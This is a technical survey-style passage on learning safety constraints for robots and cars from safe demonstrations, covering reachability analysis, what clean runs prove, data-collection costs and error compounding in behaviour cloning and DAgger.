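# Learning Safety from a Few Safe Demonstrations in Robotics and Autonomous Driving

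## What a safe demonstration shows and what it leaves out

In learning from demonstration, a person or a controller that engineers already trust performs a task while a computer records it, and a learning algorithm works out from the recording how the robot should act. A safe demonstration is a recording of a run that broke no safety requirement. For example, a car stayed in its lane and touched nothing, or a robot arm set down a glass without hitting the person beside it. Research on learning safety from such recordings aims to build robots that also avoid harm in situations the recordings do not contain, often from only a handful of runs.

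The approach appeals to engineers because safe behaviour is often easier to perform than to specify. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which competent drivers avoid even though nobody has a neat formula for "too close". Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, mention an off-road vehicle that must avoid ground that would flip it over. The drawback is that the demonstrations show only safe behaviour. As Zhou and Li (2017) point out in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, an expert can usually show how a task works but not how it fails, since the failure might wreck the vehicle.

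### Basic terms

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, in enough detail to predict what an action will do next. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough; for a robot arm, the state holds the angle and angular speed of every joint and the position of whatever the arm might hit. An action is what the controller commands, such as a brake pressure or a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, write the rule as

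$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ a random disturbance, for instance a gust of wind or a patch of ice.

A policy is the rule by which a robot picks an action from its state or observations. For example, "Brake fully once the wall is closer than 30 metres" is a crude policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a human or a trusted controller. A constraint is a condition that must hold throughout a run. It may apply to states (the car stays in its lane, the gripper keeps the cup upright) or actions (no joint motor exceeds its rated torque).

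Much of the literature packs these pieces into a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs with limits. In the notation of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, a policy $\pi$ is acceptable if, for every constraint $j$,

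$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_j(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$ under constraint $j$, $\xi_j$ is the budget for that constraint, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) gives later steps less weight. A delivery van might earn reward for arriving quickly, but incur one cost for every moment spent too near another vehicle and a second for every moment outside its lane. When the learner has only safe demonstrations, the costs and budgets are unknown. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies the case where the learner can observe the rewards but not the constraints. Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' rewards are unknown too.

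The inequality limits an average over all the runs a policy might produce, so a policy that crashes once in a great many trips can satisfy it unless the budget is exactly zero. A demonstration is only one of those runs, and one safe run doesn't show that the policy satisfies the inequality, because even a driver with bad habits will complete most trips unharmed.

### Having failed and being bound to fail

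Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall that spans the road, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}.$$

At 15 metres from the wall, the car can no longer avoid a collision, although it has touched nothing and would pass a check based only on distance. With the brakes fully on from that point, it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. If it has held its speed, its last chance to stop was half a second earlier, when nothing visible happened.

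The failure set contains the states that are failures, here those at a distance of zero or less from the wall. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the system cannot avoid reaching the failure set. For this car, it contains every combination of distance $d$ and forward speed $v$ with $d < v^2/16$. The boundary lies 6.25 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and about 56 metres away at 30 m/s.

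Qadri and colleagues call this region the backward reachable tube, while *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses "unsafe set" for the states from which the robot is doomed to fail. The states outside it form the largest controlled invariant set that excludes failure, meaning the largest set of non-failed states in which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) starts from the safe states instead, and separates those that would be acceptable if the controller had no physical limits from the smaller set that is safe given the limits it has.

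Formal definitions usually include disturbances that act against the system. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) defines the backward reachable set as the states from which the system cannot avoid failure within some time horizon under such disturbances. Which states count as unsafe therefore depends heavily on how bad a disturbance the analyst allows for. If the road may be wet and the brakes may manage only 4 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, so a car 40 metres from the wall goes from safe to unsafe.

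Engineers compute such sets with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which assigns each state a value whose sign indicates whether a safe continuation exists. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the fact that in problems of this kind the value equals the distance to the obstacle minus a nonnegative correction for the robot's dynamics. For the braking car, the correction is the stopping distance, so the value is $d - v^2/16$. At 15 metres and 20 m/s, the value is −10, which means the car needs 10 more metres to stop before the obstacle.

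Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who maximises performance has the same best policies whether they must avoid only the failure set or the whole backward reachable set, which contains every state from which failure is certain. This is because a policy that never fails can never enter a state from which failure is certain, and a policy that avoids the larger set also avoids the failure set inside it. A learner therefore cannot locate the wall from safe demonstrations alone. At best, it can find the edge of the region from which this particular car could not have stopped. That region would be larger for a loaded lorry with weaker brakes.

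### What a clean run establishes

A safe run proves that the states it visited were not failures, and that one sequence of actions led through them under that day's conditions. We can also conclude that every visited state lay outside the backward reachable set, but only with two qualifications.

The recording has to reach a state in which the robot can remain safely, for example with the car parked. If the recording stops when the car is 15 metres from the wall and still travelling at 20 m/s, it contains no violation, but in its last states the car can no longer avoid a crash.

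The other proviso concerns disturbances that could have happened but didn't. Suppose a driver follows a lorry at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, both vehicles can brake at 8 m/s², and the driver takes one second to react. If the lorry brakes hard, the driver covers 20 metres before starting to brake, so any gap under 20 metres ends in a collision. But if the lorry never brakes hard, the data will include the trip as a safe demonstration of following at 10 metres. This is Yang and Sibai's tailgating example again, and a record of collisions alone would miss it.

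A safe demonstration does not show whether the states it never visited are safe or unsafe. Lindner and colleagues make this precise with a method that describes each demonstrated policy by its average discounted features (such as how much time it spends near other cars) and accepts any new policy whose averages are a weighted mix of the demonstrated ones. They show that the accepted set cannot safely be any larger, because for any policy outside it, there are constraints under which every demonstrator behaved perfectly and the new policy is unsafe. To accept more policies, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that states close to a safe state are also safe.

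The label "safe" also does not record a margin. A driver who starts braking 26 metres from the wall and one who starts at 80 metres both produce a safe run, though the first would have hit the wall by braking more than a twentieth of a second later. Working out the margin from the recorded distances and speeds requires knowing where the wall is and how well the car brakes. When the constraint is unknown, nobody can measure how far the run stayed from it.

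A demonstration can be safe because the demonstrator was careful or because they were lucky. Zhou and Li built an example on an 8-by-8 grid, in which an agent travels from the upper-left corner to the lower-right one past some unsafe cells and has a 20% chance of moving at random at each step. The expert's policy was the best one for the true rewards, but it still had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations from this expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one, because the algorithm had learned where the goal was but treated the unsafe cells like ordinary ones.

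An expert who fails in a quarter of runs would not produce 10,000 clean ones by chance, so the set must be a selection of the good runs. Such selection is realistic because people tend to keep the runs that worked, and it means that even a very large collection may contain no information about how often the demonstrator fails. A small collection can be clean without selection, since the same expert would produce five clean runs in a row about 24% of the time and ten about 6% of the time.

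### Safe demonstrations and optimal ones

A demonstration is safe if it broke no constraint. It is also optimal if no other run that respects the constraints would have done the task better by a chosen measure, such as time, energy or path length. For example, a slow driver may be safe but not optimal if the measure is time. An optimal run also gives information about the runs that the demonstrator did not make.

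An operator guides a robot arm from a shelf to a table along a 1.1-metre path that curves around an apparently empty space. If the operator is known to take the shortest permitted path, then every shorter path the arm could physically follow must break some constraint, and the space probably contains something the arm must avoid. If the operator was just wandering, the detour is no evidence of a constraint. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, base their method on this inference. The method requires the cost function, the dynamics and the control limits. It tolerates slightly wasteful demonstrations, provided that their cost exceeds the optimum by at most a known fraction $\delta$, but this weakens the inference. With $\delta = 0.1$, a 1.1-metre path shows only that the best permitted path is at least 1.0 metre long, so paths between 1.0 and 1.1 metres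 can no longer be assumed to break a constraint.

Other methods need less from the demonstrator. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires only pairs of states and actions that show safe behaviour, and the pairs need not come from one continuous run. The method learns a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and that a controller can use to stay inside that set. It draws no inference from shortcuts the demonstrator did not take, so it has to find the edge of the safe region from known geometry and dynamics and from how densely the data cover the space.

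Lindner and colleagues prove separate results about their method for safety and optimality, which show what each property of a demonstration contributes. Their safety guarantee requires only safe demonstrations, costs that are linear in known features, and accurate averages of those features. Their proof that the learned behaviour becomes as good as the best safe behaviour as demonstrations accumulate requires demonstrators who are optimal or nearly so. Optimal demonstrators go right up to the limits set by the constraints, so their runs show where the corners of the permitted region are. A robot that learns from timid demonstrators, who stay in the middle of that region, will be safe but slow.

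A robot usually becomes too cautious if it learns from suboptimal demonstrations as though they were optimal. Yang and Sibai's method compares the expert with a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety, then attributes the differences to a constraint. When the expert deviates for some other reason, such as habit or comfort, the method marks harmless states as forbidden.

### Four claims about safety

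Someone who has trained a policy on safe demonstrations may want to call the result safe, and the word can cover claims of very different strength. Saying that certain runs had no violation is a claim of demonstrated safety. Guaranteed safety means a proof, or a bounded probability, that future runs will have none under stated assumptions. Brunke and colleagues also describe a weaker design goal, in which training merely encourages the robot to respect a constraint, for instance through a penalty for leaving the lane. A penalty alone supports no claim about how often the robot will leave it. From weak to strong, the claims are these:

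1. The demonstrations were safe. This concerns the past, and the demonstrator's behaviour rather than the robot's. To check it, one needs a definition of failure and the patience to go through the recordings.

2. The learned policy was safe in tests. Now the evidence concerns the robot itself, whose small errors can carry it into states that no demonstration contains. How much the tests are worth depends on who chose them and how. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, describe falsification, a deliberate search for disturbances that make the system fail. A long search that finds nothing is encouraging, but it yields no failure rate.

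3. The probability of failure lies below a stated figure. This takes tests drawn at random from the conditions of use, or else a model of how likely each disturbance is. It also takes a unit. Brunke and colleagues' probabilistic level of safety requires each constraint to hold with probability $p$ at each time step. With $p = 0.999$ and independent steps, a run of 1,000 steps, under two minutes at ten steps per second, has only a 37% chance of containing no violation.

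4. No failure can occur under stated assumptions. The assumptions cover the dynamics, the largest disturbance and the failure set itself, and Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee can come from nowhere else. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on a driver-assistance system for motor racing, accordingly makes the failure set part of the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers claim safety. For complex systems, Corso and colleagues warn, a formal proof may be out of reach altogether. And a proof that the car always stops in 25 metres, correct for brakes that deliver 8 m/s², does not cover the first wet morning on which they deliver 4.

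## Where safe demonstrations come from and what they cost

Robey and colleagues write that expert demonstrations of safe behaviour are "readily available or can be easily collected" in all three of their opening examples: a self-driving car in traffic, two drones that must not collide, and a robot arm that works beside laboratory staff.

Safe demonstrations of driving are easy to collect. Millions of people drive safely every day, and fleets already equipped with cameras and radar record them during normal operation. A week of one person's commuting could supply 100 minutes of driving without tailgating, which Yang and Sibai use as their example of a failure that is hard to specify.

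A trusted controller can also provide the demonstrations. Robey and colleagues used one to keep two simulated aircraft apart, starting from 400 random positions and recording each run until the aircraft were well clear of each other. They also built a web-based simulator in which people steered both aircraft without a controller's help. Neither method put real aircraft at risk, and a computer can generate 4,000 controller runs almost as easily as 400.

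However, the controller in that experiment already contained a collision-avoidance formula from earlier work. Yang and Sibai also generated their demonstrations with barrier functions they had designed themselves, though they note that a human could replace the controller. Experiments like these test whether a learner can recover a safety rule that the researchers already have. They are weak evidence that demonstrations are easy to get when nobody has the rule. The runs by human players are better evidence on that question.

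Sometimes engineers trust a controller only because it is slow. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car approaching a wall at 5 m/s can stop in about 1.6 metres, so almost any cautious rule keeps it safe. But its runs contain no states at 20 m/s, so a learner can't use them to work out when to brake at that speed.

Simulators remove the danger and most of the labour of collecting demonstrations. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) generates 2,000 simulated robot episodes in about two and a half hours from one video of a person doing a task and a scan of the scene, which take about a minute to capture. These episodes are safe under the simulator's physics, but a grip that holds in all of them may still drop a real cup that has less friction than the simulated one.

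### Recording methods and their speed

In teleoperation, a person moves a robot by remote control while a computer records data from the robot's joints and cameras. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the recording closely matches what the robot can physically do because it comes from the robot that engineers want to train. However, every recording occupies both a robot and a person. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), throughput is limited to the number of robots times the hours they operate.

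The controls range from cheap to elaborate. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), another survey, describes consumer virtual-reality headsets that track the operator's hands, controls that pass contact forces back to the operator, and wearable exoskeletons whose joints match the robot's. Some methods need no robot during recording. A camera can film a person doing the task with an inexpensive reacher-grabber, the kind used to pick up litter. In hand-over-hand teaching, the operator moves the robot's own fingers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that one such system collected data more than twice as fast as teleoperation on two tasks.

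The most detailed accounts of how long demonstrations take to collect come from experiments on picking up and placing objects. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), which introduces a system called RoboTryOn, reports 38 episodes per person-hour, with two people per teleoperation session. That is about 47 seconds of clock time per episode, of which the robot spends 22 seconds doing the task. *Real2Sem2Real* reports almost the same figure, 48 seconds per demonstration, including the time to put the objects back. So for short tasks, more than half the session is spent on resets and other handling.

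People are much faster with their own hands. In the RoboTryOn experiments, one person alone recorded 214 videos of the same kind of task in an hour. Other comparisons agree on the direction and roughly on the size:

- *RoboPaint* (2026) had trained operators collect 100 successful runs by each method across six tasks. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple pick-and-place and up to 5.33 times as long for the harder tasks.
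- *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) found that human recording and simulation were both about five times as fast as teleoperation.
- *DexViTac* (2026) measured 14.5 seconds per demonstration with a wearable device against 112.3 seconds by teleoperation. The gap may be smaller than this, since the paper also gives teleoperation a rate of 84 demonstrations an hour, which works out at 43 seconds each.

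These times may be biased in teleoperation's favor. *Duet* (2026), a study of two-robot tasks, used its most experienced operator for the robot runs and sometimes provided an assistant whose only job was to reset the workspace. An arbitrary volunteer, working alone, recorded the human runs.

Using human video also requires data and computation beyond the time spent recording. RoboTryOn turns a video of human hands into a video of robot hands, then infers the matching joint commands. Its models first had to train on almost nine hours of teleoperated recordings from three robots, and converting one 15-second video takes about 12 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Each converted video is also somewhat less useful for training than a teleoperated demonstration. With 50 teleoperated demonstrations for each of four tasks, which took 5.26 person-hours in total, the robot succeeded in 47.3%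 of trials. With 50 human videos per task, which took 0.93 person-hours in total, it succeeded in 35.7%. Doubling the videos to 100 per task raised success to 51.8% and still took less than two hours.

### What demonstrators cannot or will not show

A movement that is safe for a person may not be safe for a robot. A person who reaches past a hot pan relies on soft fingers, quick reflexes and a sense of touch, and a robot that copies the path may have none of these. RoboTryOn measured part of this gap in simulation. It translated hand movements from human videos of three tasks into robot commands by matching joint angles, then replayed the commands with the objects in their original positions. These replays succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for RoboTryOn's own conversion. The human had completed the task in every video, so the failures came from the translation.

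Teleoperation avoids the translation, but operators cannot feel the objects they handle. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that their demonstrations therefore lack the ways people use contact, such as sliding a coin to the edge of a table to pick it up. Some machines cannot be operated by a human at all. For example, nobody can command every joint of a walking robot by hand quickly enough to keep it upright.

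In such cases engineers need a controller, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) presents that option less favorably than Robey and colleagues do. It describes both hand-designed controllers and user demonstrations as often expensive and hard to extend to complex tasks, and instead lets a learning algorithm collect the initial data without either. But then the data doesn't come from a careful expert, and a robot that explores this way needs somewhere it can fail without causing harm.

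Good demonstrators also stay away from danger, which makes it hard for a learner to find out where danger begins. Robey and colleagues advise experts to show how to move away from the unsafe region, which requires starting near it. In ordinary driving, people almost never approach a wall at 20 m/s and brake at 26 metres. A team that wants such runs has to stage them, for example on an empty track with a foam wall, and can't collect them at no extra cost from everyday driving. In their simplest experiment, with a point moving in a plane, Robey and colleagues deliberately spaced the recorded states evenly across the region.

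Even coverage gets expensive quickly. To fill a region of width $r$ with samples at spacing $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of

$$\left(\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^d$$

samples. With ten steps across the region, two dimensions need about 100 samples. Two aircraft, each with two position coordinates and a heading, make six dimensions and need about a million. Robey and colleagues answer that experts concentrate on the small part of the space where useful behaviour happens, so the region to cover is much smaller than the whole. That is a fair answer for a robot that will stay in that part. Outside it, Yang and Sibai's method can again mark harmless states as forbidden.

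### Prices per hour

Sellers of robot data usually price recorded motion by the hour, but each recorded hour takes several hours of work to produce. In the RoboTryOn experiments, one person-hour of teleoperation produced 14 minutes of footage, so an hour of footage took more than four person-hours.

The Los Angeles Times reports in *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) that Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for recorded demonstrations in California. One of its operators spends eight-hour days using a pair of robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee, tipping it back into the pot by hand each time.

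Chinese prices are far lower. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a blog post that draws on disclosures by the robot makers AgiBot and Leju, puts the going rate for an hour of recorded motion at 500 to 1,000 yuan. It estimates that the labour for that hour costs 265 to 2,244 yuan, so some sellers may be losing money. Collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour. If wages are the only labour cost, even the lowest estimate implies at least ten hours of paid work per hour of recording, more than twice what the RoboTryOn laboratory needed.

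Robots add a large fixed cost. The same post reports that Leju sold 577 humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan, and that data collectors accounted for about 45% of the revenue. Sensei, a start-up that makes recording devices, says a teleoperation platform costs at least $40,000 and its own device under $300. Sensei has an interest in the comparison, but a hand-held or wearable tool without motors is bound to be much cheaper than a robot.

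Video of people doing chores is the cheapest source per hour. *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* (Jacobs) reports that Instawork, a staffing company, pays about $80 for roughly two hours of usable footage from a head-mounted phone. The founder of another data company can use only about half of what his contractors submit, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, CNN, 2026). Preparing the footage may cost more than filming it. *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites, second-hand, an unnamed industry expert who put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation for training at 500 to 700. That is one person's estimate, but it fits the general pattern that sorting and labelling cost more than recording once recording becomes cheap.

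When demonstrations come from driving logs, the driver is already in the vehicle, feels the road and would make the trip anyway, so there are no operators to hire and no scenes to reset. Most of the remaining cost comes from the sensors and from identifying which stretches of the log show safe driving.

### How many demonstrations a pretrained model needs

A few demonstrations can now teach a robot a new task because the robot often starts with a model already trained on many other demonstrations. Engineers call this earlier training pretraining, and adjusting the model to a particular task fine-tuning. Three sets of published results from Generalist, a robotics company, show how fast the task-specific share of the training data has shrunk.

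*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* found that more pretraining raised the success rates of Generalist's 2025 model in experiments with 5.6 hours of task-specific data. By April 2026, its successor, GEN-1, needed about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), compared with averages of 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without pretraining.

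In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported tests of a model on ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar. After seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. After ten small updates to its parameters using five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, it reached 83%.

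The company reported these figures for its own product. The RoboTryOn experiments, which provide an outside comparison, fine-tuned a different pretrained model, π0.5, on pick-and-place tasks for robots with many-jointed hands. The success rate was 18.8% with ten demonstrations per task, 34.8% with 30 and 47.3% with 50. A second robot reached 69.6% with 50. The tasks and hands differ too much to rank the models, but after a few dozen demonstrations, both succeeded often and still failed often.

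These small numbers of demonstrations come on top of an enormous amount of pretraining. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of recordings, which people made with wearable devices during ordinary activities. At the $40 an hour that Instawork pays for usable video, paying the people recorded would cost $20 million. The same number of hours of teleoperation at Encord's top price would cost $500 million. Micro1, a data company, told Yang that its 4,000 contractors send in more than 160,000 hours of household video a month, so they could supply half a million hours in about three months. A laboratory that downloads or licenses a pretrained model pays little of this cost, but it still depends on someone else having paid for the data.

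A robot adapted with only a few demonstrations can improvise in unsafe ways, and success rates don't show this. Generalist reports that ten updates change the parameters of GEN-1.5 by less than 0.15%, so nearly everything the robot does still comes from pretraining. It also finds that the model improvises more after fewer updates. One version learned to put a block into a bowl from data in which the bowl was always uncovered. When a sheet of paper was in the way, the robot removed it. This helped, but no demonstration had shown that moving obstacles was acceptable, and the next obstacle might be a pan of hot oil. Generalist acknowledges in its GEN-1 report that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do, and that unplanned behaviour can be a liability.

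### A budget for fifty two-minute runs

Suppose a team wants 50 safe demonstrations of a two-minute task, such as a robot arm unloading a dishwasher while a person moves nearby. The finished set would total 100 minutes. Robotics Center, a vendor, expects quality checks to reject 20–30% of runs, according to its guide *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* At a 25% rejection rate, the team would have to record 67 runs to end up with 50.

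If resetting the scene takes one minute after each run and setting up the robot takes half an hour, the session lasts 231 minutes, or 3.85 hours. Two people work on it at $40 an hour each, plus 35% for benefits and payroll taxes, the middle of the range in Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*. An engineer paid $80 an hour spends three minutes reviewing each run, and a second engineer repeats the review for the 50 runs that pass. The robot costs $40,000, and the cameras, table and safety enclosure cost another $10,000. The team spreads this $50,000 over 2,000 hours of use.

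| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 3.85 hours × 2 people × $54 | $416 |
| First review | 67 runs × 3 minutes at $80 an hour | $268 |
| Second review | 50 runs × 3 minutes at $80 an hour | $200 |
| Equipment | 3.85 hours × $25 | $96 |
| Total | | $980 |

The total is about $20 per demonstration, excluding the cost of training the model. At Encord's top rate, 100 minutes of data would cost $1,667, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. At Chinese rates, the same data would cost 833 to 1,667 yuan.

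The rejection rate does not change the total cost much. If half the runs fail the check, the team has to record 100, and the total rises to about $1,330. Whether the team already owns a robot matters much more, since buying one just for this task adds $50,000.

Variety adds to the cost. A team may want the robot to cope with four kinds of crockery, four kitchen layouts and four places where a person might stand. That makes 64 combinations, and recording 50 demonstrations of each would cost about $63,000. Teams usually record only some of the combinations and rely on the model to generalise to the rest, which saves money but leaves the robot's behaviour in those cases untested.

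### Checking that a run was safe

In this budget, review costs more than recording. Many teams spend less on review because they check whether the task went well, which is easier than checking whether it was done safely. An Encord operator deletes an attempt if he spills the coffee, and treats more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds as bad data. *RoboPaint* counts a run as successful if the operator completes the task without dropping anything or resetting the scene. A run would pass both sets of rules even if the arm swung a knife within a centimetre of someone's wrist before putting it in the drawer.

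To judge whether a demonstration was safe, reviewers need to know whether the robot touched anything it shouldn't have or pressed too hard, and whether it ended in a state where it could safely stay. They also need to know how close it came to people and how fast it was moving at the time. Video shows some of this, but contact forces need force sensors, and distances need calibrated cameras or another way to measure depth. A team that decides on its safety criteria only after recording may not have the measurements it needs.

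Lucky runs are harder to detect because nothing visibly goes wrong. The driver who followed the lorry too closely would pass any review that checks only for collisions. To reject that trip by calculation, a reviewer needs braking rates and a reaction time, and with those has nearly written down the rule that the demonstrations were meant to replace.

The difficulty does not rule out the approach, because people can often recognise a dangerous situation that they can't define. An experienced driving instructor, for example, can tell that a gap between cars is too short without using a formula. But demonstrations save a team the work of writing a complete specification only if it has reviewers whose judgement it trusts, and it has to pay them to review every run. When two reviewers disagree, the team needs to discuss the case and may have to write down a rule after all.

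A reason to pay for the second review is that small errors in review add up. If each accepted run has a 2% chance of containing a violation that the reviewers overlooked, a set of 50 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. If a method treats every demonstrated state as safe, a single such run puts a dangerous state inside the permitted region.

Synthetic runs need a separate check for physically impossible events. In some of RoboTryOn's generated videos, a transparent cup vanished from the hand lifting it, or fingers passed through the handle of an air fryer. A reviewer who looks only for collisions would miss the air fryer error, because the handle offered no resistance.

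### The dispute over unsafe runs

Safe runs give little information about where danger begins, so adding some unsafe ones seems natural. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) argue in *OSIL* that this is often feasible. Their method learns from a large collection of runs that did the task well with varying degrees of safety, plus a small set that did it well but broke the safety constraints by a wide margin. They point out that such unsafe runs often accumulate naturally, as when drivers run red lights. Labellers only need to know that a run as a whole was unsafe, not when it became unsafe, which saves much of the labelling.

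In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations. They object to methods that learn constraints from a fixed data set that partly consists of runs from policies that may break those constraints, because such data can be difficult or unsafe to collect on real systems. In place of those runs, they use computer-generated counterfactual trajectories, which are runs that the expert could have made and would have preferred if no hidden constraint had forbidden them.

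The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Burnwal and colleagues are describing violations that have already happened and been recorded, while Zhang and colleagues worry about violations that a robot would have to commit to produce the data. Running a red light usually doesn't cause a crash, so a large fleet will have many examples in its logs, and using them adds no risk. A new surgical robot has no such logs, and no hospital would let it injure patients to create them. The difficulty and risk of collecting unsafe data therefore depend on whether the machine, or one very like it, is already widely used and on how much harm a typical violation does.

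Naturally occurring violations are also a skewed sample. Logs contain many drivers who sped or followed too closely and few who drove off a bridge, so a learner gets the most examples of the mildest failures. A robot arm's archive may contain no failures at all if its operators delete every failed attempt, as Encord's operator does. The team in the budget above has already paid for the 17 runs it rejects, so keeping them would cost almost nothing, though many will show a fumbled plate rather than a threat to a person.

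Zhang and colleagues avoid the danger but need three assumptions in their main setting. They must know the expert's reward, the expert must pursue it nearly as well as the constraints allow, and a dynamics model learned from the safe runs must correctly predict what would have happened on slightly different paths. A detour the expert took out of habit would mislead this method too. They have tested it only in simulation.

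A team can also stage violations that hurt nobody, such as by driving a car into a foam wall at low speed or letting a robot arm knock over a weighted dummy. This works for dangers the team has already thought of, but it helps less with failures that nobody has managed to specify, because the team doesn't know what to stage.

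## Copying safe behaviour directly

The simplest way to use safe demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to choose the same action as the demonstrator in each recorded state. It doesn't need a reward, a stated constraint or a model of the dynamics.

### How cloning works and how it goes wrong

Training starts from $n$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and an action $a_i$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. If the actions are continuous quantities such as brake pressure, a common choice is to minimise the squared error, as Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, do for a drone:

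$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 .$$

An optimiser lowers $L$ by changing $\theta$ in small steps. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, the policy gives each action a probability, and the loss for each example is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. This loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the demonstrator's action.

Neither loss measures safety. An error of 0.2 m/s² in braking counts the same on an open road as in front of a wall. Suppose every demonstrator approaches the wall at 20 m/s, starts braking 41 metres away at a steady 5 m/s², and stops safely one metre short. The learned policy brakes at 4.8 m/s² instead, an error of 4%. When the car is 11 metres from the wall, it is travelling at 10.6 m/s, compared with 10 m/s for the demonstrators. The car could still stop in 7 metres with its brakes fully on. But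 no demonstrator brakes harder than 5 m/s², so the policy has not learned to do so, and the car hits the wall at 2.5 m/s.

Cloning can also fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the steering command with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which is straight ahead.

### How errors add up over a run

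Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm such departures can do. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $e$ be the learner's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert's, measured in states that the expert visits. The bound then follows in three steps:

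1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would have done, so it is in states the expert visits and $e$ applies. The chance of making any mistake during the run is at most $eT$.
2. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it never recovers and pays 1 at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $eT \times T = eT^2$.

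With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the learner has at most a 10% chance of making a mistake, and the expected extra cost is at most 10. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost is closer to 5, because the average mistake happens halfway through the run. But Ross and Bagnell give an example in which the extra cost does grow with $T^2$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The robot runs its current policy, and the expert says what they would have done in each state the robot reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. Now $e$ measures mistakes in the states the robot itself reaches, so a run contains $eT = 0.1$ mistakes on average. If each mistake adds a cost of 1, the expected extra cost is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning.

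More precisely, DAgger's bound is $ueT$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the car 11 metres from the wall, $u$ is small because an expert would brake harder. If a wrong action puts the car inside the backward reachable set, the expert can't prevent the crash either. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound goes back to $eT^2$, so DAgger's advantage depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes.

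The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also assumes that we add up the bad steps. If we only record whether a run contained a violation, each run counts for at most 1, and the first step of the argument limits the extra risk from cloning to at most $eT = 0.1$, the same as for DAgger. The quadratic penalty therefore disappears for a crash that ends the run, although a 10% risk of crashing is still far too high.

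### When cloning avoids the penalty

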